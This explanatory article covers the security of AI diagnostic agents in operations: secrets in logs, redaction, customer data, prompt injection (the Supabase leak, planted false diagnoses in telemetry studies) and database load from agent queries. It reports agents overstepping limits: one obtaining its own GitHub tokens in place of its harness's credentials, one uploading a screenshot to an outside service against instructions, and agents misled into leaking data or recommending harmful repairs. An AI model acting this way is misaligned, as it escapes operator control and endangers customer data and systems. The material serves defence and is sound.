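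A policy's name is a poor guide to what it permits, even when the name is accurate. In November 2025, AWS added a policy called AWSSecretsManagerClientReadOnlyAccess, which, according to AWS, lets its holder retrieve and decrypt secrets from Secrets Manager. This counts as read-only access because retrieving a password doesn't change anything.

Microsoft's equivalent is Reader, the default level for its Azure SRE Agent. Azure separates the control plane, where customers manage resources, from the data plane, which holds the resources' contents. As of April 2026, Microsoft listed one permission for Reader, `*/read`, which covers control-plane information for all resources, and no data permissions. Separate data-plane roles grant access to the secrets in Key Vault, Azure's store for secrets, according to Microsoft's guide. Reader is therefore closer to ViewOnlyAccess than to ReadOnlyAccess.

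Secrets stored in a resource's configuration are less certain to be protected, though. In November 2024, Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for General* still described the `*/read` permission as covering resources of all types "except secrets". By July 2025, Microsoft had removed that exception from the description, but the permission itself was unchanged, and neither version listed any excluded operations. The Reader role can fetch a secret from the control plane if Microsoft's engineers gave the operation that returns it a permission name ending in `/read`.

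Security researchers have found read permissions in Azure that expose credentials. The security-testing company Cymulate traced a credential for an Azure health-monitoring service to an operation whose permission ends in `/read`, so it matches the Reader role's pattern. Token Security's *Azure's Role Roulette* (2025) describes several built-in roles that grant more than Microsoft intended, along with a flaw that exposed the keys for VPNs, the encrypted links between a company's cloud and its offices. A user with few permissions could combine the two to enter a company's internal network. Conference Intel's *Permission Impossible*, an unofficial summary of a talk on these findings, reports that Microsoft has patched the VPN flaw, which it traces to an operation that returned the key in response to a GET request. Azure treated that request as an ordinary read. In a similar mistake, Kubernetes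 let a GET request open a connection that could carry commands.

### Whether agents use the credentials they find

An agent that reads a token may ignore it, report it or use it. Microsoft's engineers describe two relevant incidents with Azure SRE Agent, neither of which involved an attacker.

In the first, a customer had left a credential in its code repository. While investigating a problem, the agent found the credential, repeated it in its report, and stored it in its memory with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft calls this well-intentioned but counts it as a failure, because the credential was now in an investigation summary and a memory store that nobody would think to check when replacing passwords. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent's memory files last from one session to the next, so a later session could have read the credential.

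In the second incident, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired while it was preparing code changes during an early test. The agent read its own source code, worked out the login procedure, and asked a researcher to complete a login. It then saved the new tokens to disk for reuse. A person approved that login, so the agent did not steal anything. But the surrounding software was supposed to decide what access the agent had, and the agent had replaced that software's credential with one it had obtained itself.

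The most likely reason for the difference is that the agent needed a credential for its task in the second case but not in the first. If so, the shop's agent has little reason to use the refund token, because issuing a refund wouldn't help explain a database lock. It would have more reason to try checkout's database password if its own role were refused a query it considered important. This is an inference from two incidents at one company. Microsoft doesn't report how many investigations the agent completed without such trouble, so we can't calculate how often it occurs. The incidents are still good evidence that an agent can seek access without hostile prompting, since a company has little reason to invent failures of its own product.

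An agent's restraint is also hard to rely on. The team may switch to a new model, or someone may plant an instruction to use the token. The shop is better protected if it keeps the token away from the agent or makes it useless where the agent runs.

### Keeping secrets out of readable places

The most reliable fix is to stop writing the secret where the agent can read it. The shop's programmer can change the error handler so that it logs the order number and the error but not the token. The team can replace secrets typed directly into pod definitions with references to Secret objects. For Lambda, Datadog recommends storing the secret in a vault and putting only a reference in the function's settings.

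Correcting a handler or upgrading a driver doesn't remove secrets already in the logs. The team also has to replace the exposed secret, then check whether anyone has used it. Khan advises searching the cloud provider's records for unexpected token exchanges and vault access.

The shop should also decide in advance what the agent does when it finds a secret. The agent should report the secret's location and type without quoting its value, so that the engineer can replace it. Tyk recommends knowing before an incident which of the agent's own tokens to replace. It makes sense to plan for replacing the payment token too, because doing so in a hurry could stop checkout from taking payments.

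### Redaction before the model reads the text

Redaction removes or masks sensitive values before the agent receives the data. A field-based filter masks values by the name of the field that holds them, such as `password` or `authorization`. A pattern-based filter looks for text with a recognisable shape, such as the fixed prefix that some companies put at the start of their tokens. Each misses secrets that the other would catch, and some get past both. Suppose checkout writes these lines:

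```text
01:53:07 payment failed order=48213 authorization="pay_live_EXAMPLE"
01:53:09 retry failed, sent header pay_live_EXAMPLE
01:53:12 cannot connect to postgres://checkout:EXAMPLE@db/shop
```

A field-based filter masks the token in the first line but misses it in the second, where it is part of an ordinary sentence. A filter that looks for `pay_live_` catches the token in both lines. Neither filter catches the database password in the third line, which has no field name and no fixed prefix. The shop could add a pattern for passwords inside connection addresses, but it would first have to know that its programs print them.

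The scanner cloud-audit has a similar limit. It flags Lambda functions that have environment variables with names containing words such as SECRET, PASSWORD, API_KEY or TOKEN. Many programs store a full connection string, including the password, in a variable named `DATABASE_URL`, which contains none of those four words.

A broader redaction pattern misses fewer secrets but also hides more of the information the agent needs. If the filter removes every long random string, it also removes the request IDs that let an agent match an error in one system to a record in another.

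Microsoft concluded from the incident with the customer's credential that secrets have to be redacted before text reaches the model. Once the model has read a secret, it can spread to memory, to notes and to other agents working on the same incident, and a later instruction can't undo that. Microsoft is piloting a filter to do this internally and promises only that it will keep out "recognized secrets". It has not published how many secrets the filter misses.

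A single miss rate would be of limited use to the shop. If forty failed payments log the same token in the same format, a filter will mask either all forty copies or none. The shop needs to know which formats the filter misses. It can find out by listing the ways its programs log errors, putting a fake secret in each format, and running the lines through the filter. It should repeat the test when a program's logging changes.

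### Short-lived and narrow tokens

An expiring token limits how long a leak matters. Azure's managed identity tokens last about an hour, according to Microsoft, and the tokens Azure SRE Agent uses for individual tool calls work only once. If the shop's payment token expired after an hour, anyone who found it in last month's logs would be unable to use it.

Expiry gives much less protection during an incident. The handler logs the token at 1:53, and the agent may read it ten minutes later, when an hour-long token could still be valid for most of an hour. A single-use token is better, but the shop's handler logs failed requests, and if a request never reached the payment service, its token may still be unused.

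Restricting what the token can do limits the harm from the moment it leaks. Checkout has to take payments but may never need to issue refunds. If the payment service offers separate permissions, the shop can give checkout a token that only permits taking payments and reserve refund permission for the program that support staff use. The leak would still need repair, but the agent could not use the token to issue refunds.

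Microsoft goes furthest in protecting the credentials its own agent uses. Programs in the agent's isolated machine receive a stand-in for the real credential. When a program sends a request, a proxy outside the machine checks that the stand-in belongs to the current tool call and that the destination and operation are approved. The proxy inserts a short-lived credential only if these checks pass. The agent can't quote or memorise a credential that never enters its machine, but it could still read the refund token in checkout's log.

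The shop can also block the agent's tools from connecting to the payment service, since diagnosis doesn't require it. Microsoft found that a list of permitted destinations isn't enough in general, because a stolen credential often works at a service the agent must reach anyway. Checkout's database password, for example, works on PostgreSQL, which the agent needs. The shop can protect the database better with an MCP server that always logs in as `triage_agent` and gives the model no way to supply another login.

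### Decoy credentials

A decoy is a credential that no program needs, planted where an intruder might find it. Any attempt to use it raises an alarm, because nobody has a legitimate reason to try. The shop could create a cloud account, put its key in a log line, and have its monitoring software page an engineer if anyone tries to use the key. The account must have no permissions, because anyone who found the key could use whatever access it gave.

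This would alert the shop if its agent, or someone who had read the agent's reports, tried out credentials. It wouldn't detect an agent that reads the key and copies it into a ticket, because copying doesn't contact the service that raises the alarm. It also wouldn't prevent misuse of a real token elsewhere in the log.

Decoys can also interfere with diagnosis. An agent that finds one at 2 a.m. may reasonably report a leaked key, and the engineer has to work out whether the key matters while checkout is still slow. The shop could give the on-call engineers a list of decoys, stored where the agent can't read it. Before the agent starts work in production, it is also worth planting decoys in a test copy of the shop, where a false alarm is less disruptive and the team can see what the agent does with a key it has no reason to use.

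## Customer data: who receives it and how hostile text can draw it out

After a leak, the shop can replace the payment token in checkout's log, but it can't replace a customer's name and home address. The damage depends on who receives the data, how long they keep it, and whether an outsider can trick the agent into handing it over.

### The path of one customer's record

The `triage_agent` role can't read the customer records in `sales`, but the agent can still receive customer data. Suppose checkout's programmers begin every SQL statement with a comment that gives the order number and the customer's email address, to make slow queries easier to trace. PostgreSQL ignores the comment when it runs the statement but shows it in the list of sessions. When the agent looks for the lock at 2 a.m., it receives forty waiting statements, and one of them contains the email address of a customer called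 Maria.

| Where Maria's address is | Who can read it there | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL's list of sessions | Administrators and roles with monitoring permission | Until the session runs another statement or ends |
| The MCP server's log, if the server records results | Whoever runs the server | As long as the team keeps that log |
| The agent's context, the text the model works from | The model and the software around it | Until the investigation ends or the software condenses older text |
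| The model provider's systems | The provider's staff, under its own rules | As the contract allows |
| The stored transcript | Everyone who can open the agent's past conversations | Often until someone deletes it |
| The agent's memory | Later sessions, whoever starts them | Until someone deletes or replaces the entry |
| The incident ticket | Everyone with access to the ticket queue | Often for years |
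| The chat channel | Its members, people who join later, and connected apps | Until the company's retention setting removes it |

The address reaches the ticket and the chat only if the agent quotes the statement as evidence. Kiro's agent links each claim to the query behind it, which is safer for customer data because the reader needs permission to open the result. A link works for logs but not for the list of sessions, which will have changed by the time anyone looks. For a session, the agent can give its number and waiting time without the statement.

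How long the provider keeps its copy of the data depends on the contract. In 2025, OpenAI's standard API terms let it keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Anthropic's commercial terms also provided for deletion within 30 days, but allowed Anthropic up to two years to delete material that its safety filters had flagged. Both companies offered some customers an agreement to retain nothing. These terms change and can differ between products, so the shop has to check the current terms for its own account.

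A court can also override a provider's normal deletion practices. In May 2025, a US judge in The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve data it would normally have deleted, including data from API customers without a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI's duty to keep new data under that order ended in September.

A team can avoid sending logs to an AI company by running the model itself, as in the CNCF walkthrough that Tyk examined, which uses a small model inside the cluster. Customer data can still end up in the transcript, the ticket and the chat.

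Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose attaching a confidentiality label to each piece of data when the agent first reads it. Software outside the model would check the label whenever the data moves, for example from the context into memory. Every summary has to keep the label because later checks depend on it. Their design also keeps audit records, which they warn can hold sensitive text, so they recommend scrambling stored identifiers and restricting access to the full text. They would also keep the original conversation for as long as any memory that came from it, so the shop would have to delete both to erase Maria's address.

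A shared agent can also pass data to colleagues who couldn't read it themselves. A trainee in the shop's chat channel may have no access to the database but can ask an agent that has it. Microsoft calls this a confused deputy and has built Azure SRE Agent so that the user's role determines which tools and memory the session gets.

An agent can send customer data to a company nobody chose. In a test at Microsoft, engineers asked an agent to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert. It had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free text-recognition service it found on the public internet. The agent's instructions forbade this, but the network didn't block the upload. The screenshot was only a test image, but a real one could have shown customers' details.

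### What data-protection law asks

Reading personal data counts as processing under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 4 lists retrieval, consultation and use as examples, so an agent that only reads Maria's data is still processing it, which requires a lawful basis.

Article 5's data minimisation rule requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The article also forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. Diagnosing the lock requires knowing which session blocks which and for how long, but not Maria's email address. Article 25 requires the shop's systems to minimise data by default, including by limiting how many people can access it. A ticket queue open to the whole company is hard to reconcile with that limit.

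The shop decides why and how to use Maria's data, which makes it the controller. A model provider that handles the data on the shop's behalf is a processor, and Article 28 requires a contract between them. The contract must require the provider to follow the shop's documented instructions, bind its staff to confidentiality, and delete or return the data when the service ends. The provider also needs the shop's authorisation before it passes the data to another company. The text-recognition website in Microsoft's test had no such contract, so uploading real customer data to it could have been illegal as well as a security failure.

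If the shop were a US pharmacy that bills health insurers electronically, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) would also apply. Its minimum-necessary rule, in section 164.502(b) of the federal regulations, requires reasonable efforts to limit health information to the minimum needed for the purpose. Section 164.514(d) requires the pharmacy to identify which staff need which categories of information, and bars it from using an entire medical record without specific justification. The rule's exemption for disclosures to a health care provider for treatment wouldn't cover fixing a slow checkout. A model provider that handled the records for the pharmacy would be a business associate and would need a contract that meets HIPAA's terms.

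Neither law bans a diagnostic agent from reading customer records. Both make the team justify the amount, which is awkward because nobody knows at the start of an incident what the diagnosis will need. A team can still decide by type of fault. Suppose some orders get stuck after payment and the agent needs to see which ones. The administrator can give it a masked view, a stored query that omits or disguises sensitive columns:

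```sql
CREATE SCHEMA diagnostics;
CREATE VIEW diagnostics.order_states AS
  SELECT order_id, status, created_at, updated_at
  FROM sales.orders;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA diagnostics TO triage_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON diagnostics.order_states TO triage_agent;
```

By default, PostgreSQL reads the underlying table with the permissions of the view's owner, so the agent needs no access to `sales`. The agent can read when each order stopped moving, but not names or addresses. The view's contents are still personal data for the shop, which can connect an order number to Maria. But they reveal far less if they leak.

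The view has no effect on the list of sessions, where Maria's email address appears in the text of a statement. The shop can remove the address from the comment and keep the order number. It can also give the agent a fixed query, such as the `show_blocking_sessions` tool, that doesn't return the statements.

### Private data, hostile text and a way out

The comment can also carry a prompt injection. Customers type their own email addresses, so unless checkout checks them strictly, a stranger can put an injection in that field for the agent to read in the list of sessions. Strangers can also get text into the logs through failed logins, search terms and web addresses. Support tickets are an even easier route, because the shop invites strangers to write them.

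The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, uses the name "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an outsider steal data through an agent:

- The agent can reach private data.
- It reads text that an outsider may have written.
- It has some way to send information to that outsider.

A language model receives the team's instructions and a stranger's support ticket in the same stream of text, and it has no reliable way to keep the ticket from influencing what it does next. If the ticket asks for private data, the agent may fetch the data and, if it has a way to send information out, deliver it. Each step uses permissions the agent legitimately has.

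Removing any one of the three conditions stops the theft, so a team doesn't have to solve prompt injection in general. A diagnostic agent can hardly avoid the second condition, exposure to hostile text, because it needs logs and tickets as evidence. The team can instead remove the agent's access to private data or its means of sending data out. The means of sending data out is easier to overlook, because the people who set up an agent think about what it can read and change, and writing a report doesn't seem to be either.

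### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases for other companies and offers an MCP server for them. In mid-2025, the security firm General Analysis showed how a support ticket could make an agent connected to that server leak a private table.

The demonstration relied on row-level security, a PostgreSQL feature that limits which rows of a table each role can see. *When AI Has Root*, a blog post by the access-control software vendor Pomerium, describes the three parties. A customer could only create a ticket and messages of their own. A human support worker could read and answer tickets but could not access sensitive tables. A developer used the coding agent Cursor, which connected with `service_role`, a credential designed to bypass row-level security.

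An attacker posing as a customer filed a ticket containing instructions for the agent, Cursor. When a developer asked Cursor to show the latest tickets, it read the instructions, fetched a private table of integration tokens, and added them to the ticket as a new message, which the attacker could then read. Pomerium points out that none of this violated a database permission.

Willison observes that most attacks of this kind depend on someone combining several MCP servers, whereas Supabase's server met all three conditions by itself. Read-only mode, which Supabase's documentation already recommended, would have blocked the new message, the only way the demonstration got data out, but the agent would still have read the tokens. Willison therefore considers the risk enormous even in read-only mode and wanted Supabase to warn its customers more plainly.

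Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) presents the attack as a scenario someone could set up with a default server and Cursor. General Analysis demonstrated a flaw in this setup without stealing a real customer's data. Supabase's engineers planned finer-grained permissions and a model to detect injection attempts, though they conceded that this detection isn't perfect.

Row-level security failed in the demonstration only because the agent's credential bypassed it. Under a role subject to the rules, the agent could have listed the tickets but received nothing from the table of tokens. Such rules would help when Maria complains about a missing order, because the administrator could limit that session to her rows. They are less useful at 2 a.m., when the fault affects customers across the whole shop and a masked view fits better. Superusers and, by default, the table's owner also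 bypass the rules, so the administrator should test them while logged in as the agent's role.

### Ways out of a read-only agent

A database that refuses writes closes one way out. An agent that reports to anyone has others.

| Way out | How data leaves | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets and support cases | The agent quotes data where a customer or supplier can read it | Post only to internal tickets |
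| Links and images in a report | The chat program fetches an address that has data written into it | Show the agent's links as plain text and turn off automatic previews |
| The agent's own tools | A shell or browser sends data to an outside site | Block outbound traffic except to approved destinations |
| Shared services on the approved list | The agent posts to an attacker's account on a site it may use | Approve individual accounts or repositories |
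| Database functions that contact other servers | A query makes the database open the connection | Withhold those functions and block the database machine's own outbound traffic |

Blocking outbound traffic is the strongest of these limits because it doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. The isolated machine and proxy that Microsoft now uses would stop the agent from repeating the upload in the screenshot test.

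The approved list has to be precise. An attacker can open a GitHub account as easily as the shop can, so an agent allowed to contact all of GitHub could send data to the attacker's account. Microsoft's proxy approves only one repository for each credential.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) argues that, for agents on Kubernetes, "the model is not a security boundary" and that a team should treat the agent as though it were already hostile, limiting what it can reach and send out. On that view, a model's resistance to prompt injection is welcome but doesn't justify giving the agent wider network access.

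These limits work poorly on the ticket itself, because the agent has to report somewhere. A team can restrict who reads the ticket, but the engineer on call will always be one of the readers. An outsider who can influence the report can therefore still reach someone with permission to change production.

### A false diagnosis planted in telemetry

Willison's three conditions are what an attacker needs to steal data. An attacker who wants the shop to damage its own systems needs only for the agent to read hostile text and for someone to act on the agent's conclusion.

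*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of attack. AIOps is the industry's name for using AI in IT operations. The attacker has no login and doesn't know which agent or model the target uses. The attacker sends requests that fail, and the application records each failure together with text from the request. In that text, the attacker describes a believable but false cause for the errors and a repair that would weaken the system, without giving the agent any orders.

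The experiment combined three test applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs: installing software from an attacker's source, reverting to a version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting. Pasquini and colleagues ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials. The agents could read logs, metrics and traces, run shell commands, and submit a solution. An attack counted as successful if the agent's proposed repair matched the planted one. Another model judged whether they matched, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 trials they checked by hand.

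The attack succeeded in 90% of trials. It worked less often on a hotel-booking application (82%), where the attacker could insert text only into the web addresses recorded in traces, and the encoding of those addresses garbled it. The attack produced the false diagnosis in 84% of trials with GPT-4.1, the newer of the two models, and in 96% with GPT-4o.

The researchers also tried ordinary prompt injection on the combination that had been easiest to attack, using ten well-known phrasings that try to override an agent's instructions. None succeeded, and in just over half of those runs the agent recognised the text as malicious. A team that tests its agent only with such crude commands could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe. Microsoft's and Meta's injection detectors missed all of the false diagnoses, and a third detector, DataSentinel, missed 85%.

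The 90% figure probably overstates the danger to a shop in the middle of a real incident. In the tests, the attacker's failed requests produced the errors that the agent was investigating, so there was no real fault in the applications for it to find. In the shop, the agent would find a lock and a new version of the stock import as well as the planted explanation. Both models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist better. But an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

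### Replacing outsiders' text with placeholders

The same researchers built a defence called AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text before the agent sees it, without checking whether the text is hostile.

During set-up, AIOpsShield sends requests containing a unique marker to the application, then searches the logs, metrics and traces for the marker to find where an outsider could write text. For each entry where the marker appears, it builds a template that separates the fixed parts from the outsider's part. When the agent requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces the outsider's part with a placeholder such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still tell that one user caused fifty errors. Engineers can open the original entry.

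When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with this defence in place, none succeeded. They also tested whether the defence made the agent worse at its job, using 12 tasks with simulated faults and no attacker. The agent completed 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it.

That small difference is encouraging but weak evidence. The agent failed five of the tasks every time in both conditions, so those tasks could not have shown any loss. The simulated faults, such as a wrong network port or a missing database user, were also unrelated to what customers typed. If an unusual character in a delivery address crashed the shop's checkout, the placeholder would hide the clue the agent needed most.

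The security result is also limited because the researchers reused their existing attacks and didn't try new ones designed to get around the defence. The defence depends on its set-up finding every place where an outsider can write, and free-form log lines may fit no template. It doesn't protect against text that enters by another route, such as a poisoned tool.

Placeholders would reduce the customer data the shop's agent receives, as well as what outsiders can say to it. If the set-up covered checkout's statements in the list of sessions, Maria's email address would become "Email#7" before it reached the model, the provider or the ticket. Placeholders would not cover personal details that the shop's own staff had written.

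### What experiments in 2026 add

Two studies from 2026 test similar attacks, though neither repeats the AIOps experiment.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) planted harmful commands in cloud logs and similar records, then gave those records to agents based on eight models. When their instructions invited them to investigate and fix problems, the agents issued the planted command in between 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). The test software intercepted every command, so nothing ran. With an added instruction to report findings without executing any fix, seven of the models issued the command in fewer than 2% of trials, but Llama still did so in 30%.

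This supports using read-only agents. Shah argues that an agent that can only read logs and resource descriptions can't run an attacker's commands, whatever it reads. But the experiment counted commands and didn't score the written reports, so a model that followed the instruction not to execute anything may still have recommended the planted command to its user.

Shah also found that Azure's filter flagged one of the 32 hostile entries and Google's flagged none, although both detected the same text without the surrounding log format. AWS's filter didn't inspect tool results. Even without an attacker, Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials on harmless logs, some of which only recorded repairs that people had already completed.

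*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tests a setup closer to an agent that only reports. GPT-4o mini, with no tools, read security logs and produced a label, a summary or advice. With no defence, text that imitated the structure of a log corrupted 96% of summaries of real attacks. Telling the model that the log fields were untrusted data reduced this to 75%, forcing it to choose from prepared answers reduced it to 38%, and filtering suspicious words out of the logs reduced it to 27%.

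The corrupted summaries usually left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. Few contained an outright false label, so a check for false labels would have missed nearly all of them. The study covers security monitoring and used one small model and artificial logs, so its percentages don't apply to diagnosing a slow checkout. It does show that an agent without any tools can mislead the person who reads its summary.

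### When a person carries out the recommendation

Suppose an attacker's text in the shop's logs blames a healthy program and suggests a harmful change, and the agent repeats this in its report. PostgreSQL and Kubernetes would block the agent from making the change, but not an engineer whose role permits it. If the engineer follows the report, the attacker's change reaches production even though the read-only role worked as the shop intended.

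Human review helps only if the engineer notices that something is wrong. Pasquini and colleagues designed their false repairs to look like common, valid ones, and saw agents make them more convincing. In one trial, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker hadn't supplied, and added it to the false explanation. The 90% figure covers only what agents recommended, because the researchers did not test whether engineers would follow the advice.

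A structured report can narrow what the agent may recommend. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) describes security agents that query a single read-only index, with limits on the number of queries and on the records each query returns. Each agent must submit a report with fixed fields and choose its action from an approved list. Of 18 simulated attacks, 13 ended in a correct network block, and the software rejected four badly formed reports. The limit on records also led one agent to group and count connections instead of reading each one, which would reduce the customer data an agent takes in.

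Barbieri and colleagues did not test prompt injection. They acknowledge that a crafted log line could still lead the agent to a wrong conclusion, but argue that the approved list limits the damage. A list of approved repairs for the shop would exclude installing software from an unknown source, but it would probably include restoring an earlier version of a program, because that is the correct repair for the stock import. In the AIOps study, restoring an earlier version was the harmful repair that agents accepted most often, in 93% of trials.

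The engineer therefore has to check the sources of the report's evidence as well as its recommendations. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the interface should show the source of each field and that the model should cite the fields behind any conclusion that nothing is wrong. The shop's agent could also cite the fields behind every cause it proposes and mark those that outsiders can write to. Its diagnosis of the stock import would pass this check because PostgreSQL itself records which session holds the lock and Kubernetes records when the new version started. If the only support for a repair is text from a failed request or a customer's ticket, the engineer should confirm the cause elsewhere before changing anything.

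## When diagnostic queries overload the system under diagnosis

An agent has to run more queries to confirm a suspicious diagnosis, and in the shop those queries run on the same database that forty checkouts are waiting for. A read-only role doesn't limit the load these queries create, so a single query can still read all of the shop's largest table.

A large diagnostic read can slow or stop other work on a database, a risk engineers easily overlook. In Arthur's *An AI Agent Debugs a Postgres I/O Spike*, an engineer used Claude to investigate unusually heavy disk reads on a PostgreSQL database. Early on, the agent called the wrong function, computed an age of 1.78 billion for an internal record whose true age was 153, and spent about two hours on an emergency that didn't exist. The engineer refused to change anything during that time, reasoning that one can discard a diagnostic read "with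 no consequences". That was roughly true here because most of the queries read small internal tables. Larger reads would have been riskier, especially since an agent keeps sending queries for as long as it pursues a false theory.

### How a SELECT slows other work

PostgreSQL keeps recently used data in memory and fetches the rest from disk. If a diagnostic query can't use an index, a sorted structure that leads straight to the matching rows, PostgreSQL reads the whole table. This full scan competes with checkout's queries for the disk, and PostgreSQL has no setting that gives checkout priority. PostgreSQL limits how much of its own memory a large scan can take over, but the scan can still push other tables' data out of the operating system's cache, so checkout's queries have to read from disk more often.

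A SELECT can also fill the disk. When a sort or a count exceeds its memory limit, PostgreSQL writes intermediate results to temporary files, even in a read-only transaction. MIT Open Learning's *20260324 mitlearn outage* (2026) describes how this took down a teaching site for more than three hours. A new release had added a count to a common query, and the temporary files used up the database's storage. MIT's two most senior engineers had reviewed the change carefully, and the test system showed no problem because it held far less data. That query came from the site's own software, but an AI agent writes its queries during the incident, so they usually get no review or testing.

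Long reads also delay cleanup. When checkout reduces a stock count, PostgreSQL writes a new version of the row and keeps the old one, because a query that started earlier may still need it. A background process called vacuum later removes the old versions. While an agent's query runs, vacuum has to keep every version that checkout has replaced since the query started, even in tables the query doesn't read. Busy tables grow, and later queries have to read past the old versions. In the shop, the import's open transaction has been delaying cleanup in this way since 1:50. If the engineer ends the import while the agent is still running a long query, vacuum still has to wait for the agent's query to finish.

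Locks can turn a slow read into a complete stop. Every SELECT takes a lock called ACCESS SHARE on the tables it reads. According to PostgreSQL's manual, this lock conflicts only with ACCESS EXCLUSIVE, so a SELECT normally blocks nobody. But many forms of ALTER TABLE, the command that changes a table's structure, need ACCESS EXCLUSIVE, as Crunchy Data's *Explicit Locking* sets out, and a transaction normally holds its locks until it ends. Suppose the new stock import had added a column, and restoring the old version removes it again:

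1. At 2:10, the engineer ends the import's session. The agent has just started a six-minute query on the stock table.
2. At 2:11, the engineer runs ALTER TABLE to remove the column. The command waits for the agent's query to finish.
3. Checkout sends new queries on the stock table. They conflict with the waiting ALTER TABLE, so PostgreSQL queues them behind it.

Until 2:16, no new checkout can read the stock table, although the agent is only reading and the engineer's change hasn't begun. The original fault affected only the products in the locked rows. The engineer can limit the wider blockage to a few seconds by setting `lock_timeout` before the ALTER TABLE, so that the command times out and the queued checkouts can proceed.

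### Why LIMIT may not reduce the work

Many teams tell their agents to add LIMIT to each query. This caps the number of rows PostgreSQL returns, but not always the number it reads. Suppose the shop records every stock change in a table called `stock_changes`, and the agent asks for the latest ten:

```sql
SELECT * FROM inventory.stock_changes
ORDER BY changed_at DESC LIMIT 10;
```

With an index on `changed_at`, PostgreSQL can find the ten latest rows by reading a few pages. Without one, it has to read every row. A count can also read many rows to return just one. A search for ten rows with a rare value can read the whole table, because PostgreSQL continues until it finds ten matches or runs out of rows.

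### How agents query databases

An engineer usually reads a query's result and thinks before running another. Agents can work faster and repeat themselves more. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at Berkeley that measured this.

The first experiment used BIRD, a set of questions that a model answers by writing SQL. Allowing more attempts raised the success rate by 14% to 70%, so an agent has a good reason to keep querying. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini make 50 separate attempts at each question and compared the steps PostgreSQL-style databases would take to run them. Distinct steps often made up less than 10–20% of the total, so most of the work repeated what another attempt had already done.

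In the second experiment, OpenAI's o3 model made two attempts at each of 22 tasks that involved combining data from two databases. It sent an average of 12.67 SQL queries per attempt, of which only 1.26 attempted the whole question. The rest mostly explored tables and columns or tried out part of an answer. When the researchers told the model which columns held the relevant information, the average fell to 10.38 queries. A written description of the shop's tables could therefore reduce load as well as save time.

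About half of the o3 attempts at these data-analysis tasks failed. *Your AI SRE needs better observability, not bigger models* (Chawla, 2026) reports that in a fault-diagnosis test by ClickHouse, which sells a database for telemetry, agents sent between 6 and 27 queries per investigation. The two sources broadly agree on the number of queries, but neither measures how much each query slowed a live system.

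Research in 2026 has addressed other problems. *BranchBench* (2026) tests databases with agents that make thousands of temporary copies to try out changes. *Efficient LLM Serving for Agentic Workflows* (2026) looks for repeated work in calls to the language model, and *Cost-Aware Optimization for Agentic Query Execution* (2026) covers choosing an agent's next step by its cost. An abstract for a November 2026 QCon SF talk, by a speaker who has operated a PostgreSQL platform, is closer to the shop's problem. It describes agents that retry failures indefinitely and open many short-lived connections, but gives no figures.

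### What nine scans would do to the shop

In an illustrative example, three alarms fire at 2 a.m., and each starts an agent session, as each ticket does at Kiro. All three agents run the query for the latest stock changes. Their tool times out after 60 seconds, and each agent makes three attempts in total.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Size of `stock_changes`, without a useful index | 120 GB |
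| Speed of the disk | 500 MB per second |
| Customers' normal use of the disk | 200 MB per second |
| Capacity left for the agents | 300 MB per second |
| Agents × attempts | 3 × 3 = 9 scans |

One scan at 300 MB per second takes 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes, so every attempt reaches the 60-second limit. The tool's limit doesn't necessarily stop the query. Unless the tool tells PostgreSQL to cancel it, PostgreSQL by default carries on and notices that the caller has gone only when it tries to send the result. Two minutes after the first attempt, nine scans are running:

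- Data to read: 9 × 120 GB = 1,080 GB
- Time needed: 1,080,000 MB ÷ 300 MB per second = 3,600 seconds, or one hour

An hour is the worst case under these assumptions. PostgreSQL can share reads among simultaneous scans of the same table, and with perfect sharing all nine would finish in about nine minutes. The calculation also assumes that customers keep their 200 MB per second, but PostgreSQL doesn't reserve it for them, so the scans would take some of it and slow checkout further. If customers change 50 stock counts a second, an hour of scanning would also keep vacuum from removing 180,000 old row versions.

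### What a read replica solves

If the agents query a read replica, their scans no longer use the main database's disks, memory or connections. An advisory lock that an agent takes on the replica also has no effect on the import, which runs on the main database. But a replica has its own list of sessions, and it has several other limits that matter in an incident.

The replica copies the main database by replaying its log of changes, so its data always lags by some amount. A large data load on the main database makes the replica write the same data, and the agent's queries compete with that work, as PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby* explains. The fault the agent is diagnosing at the shop is an import, so the replica may be slowest just when the agent needs it.

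The replica can also cancel the agent's query. Vacuum on the main database may remove old row versions that a query on the replica still needs, because the main database has no record of that query. The removal then reaches the replica through the log. By default, the replica can delay applying it for up to 30 seconds before canceling the query. The 30 seconds start when the change arrives, so a replica that is already behind may allow the query less time. On a busy table, an agent that retries the same long query may fail repeatedly.

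An administrator can raise the limit, but the replica then falls further behind for everyone who reads from it. The alternative is to turn on `hot_standby_feedback`, which makes the replica report the oldest data its queries need so that vacuum on the main database leaves that data in place. This prevents most of these cancellations, but old data builds up on the main database. CYBERTEC's *What hot_standby_feedback in PostgreSQL really does* warns that a replica query that never ends can bloat the main database's tables. PostgreSQL's manual points out that this delays cleanup no more than running the query on the main database would, and the replica still takes the load of the scan. The setting doesn't help with conflicts caused by `ALTER TABLE`.

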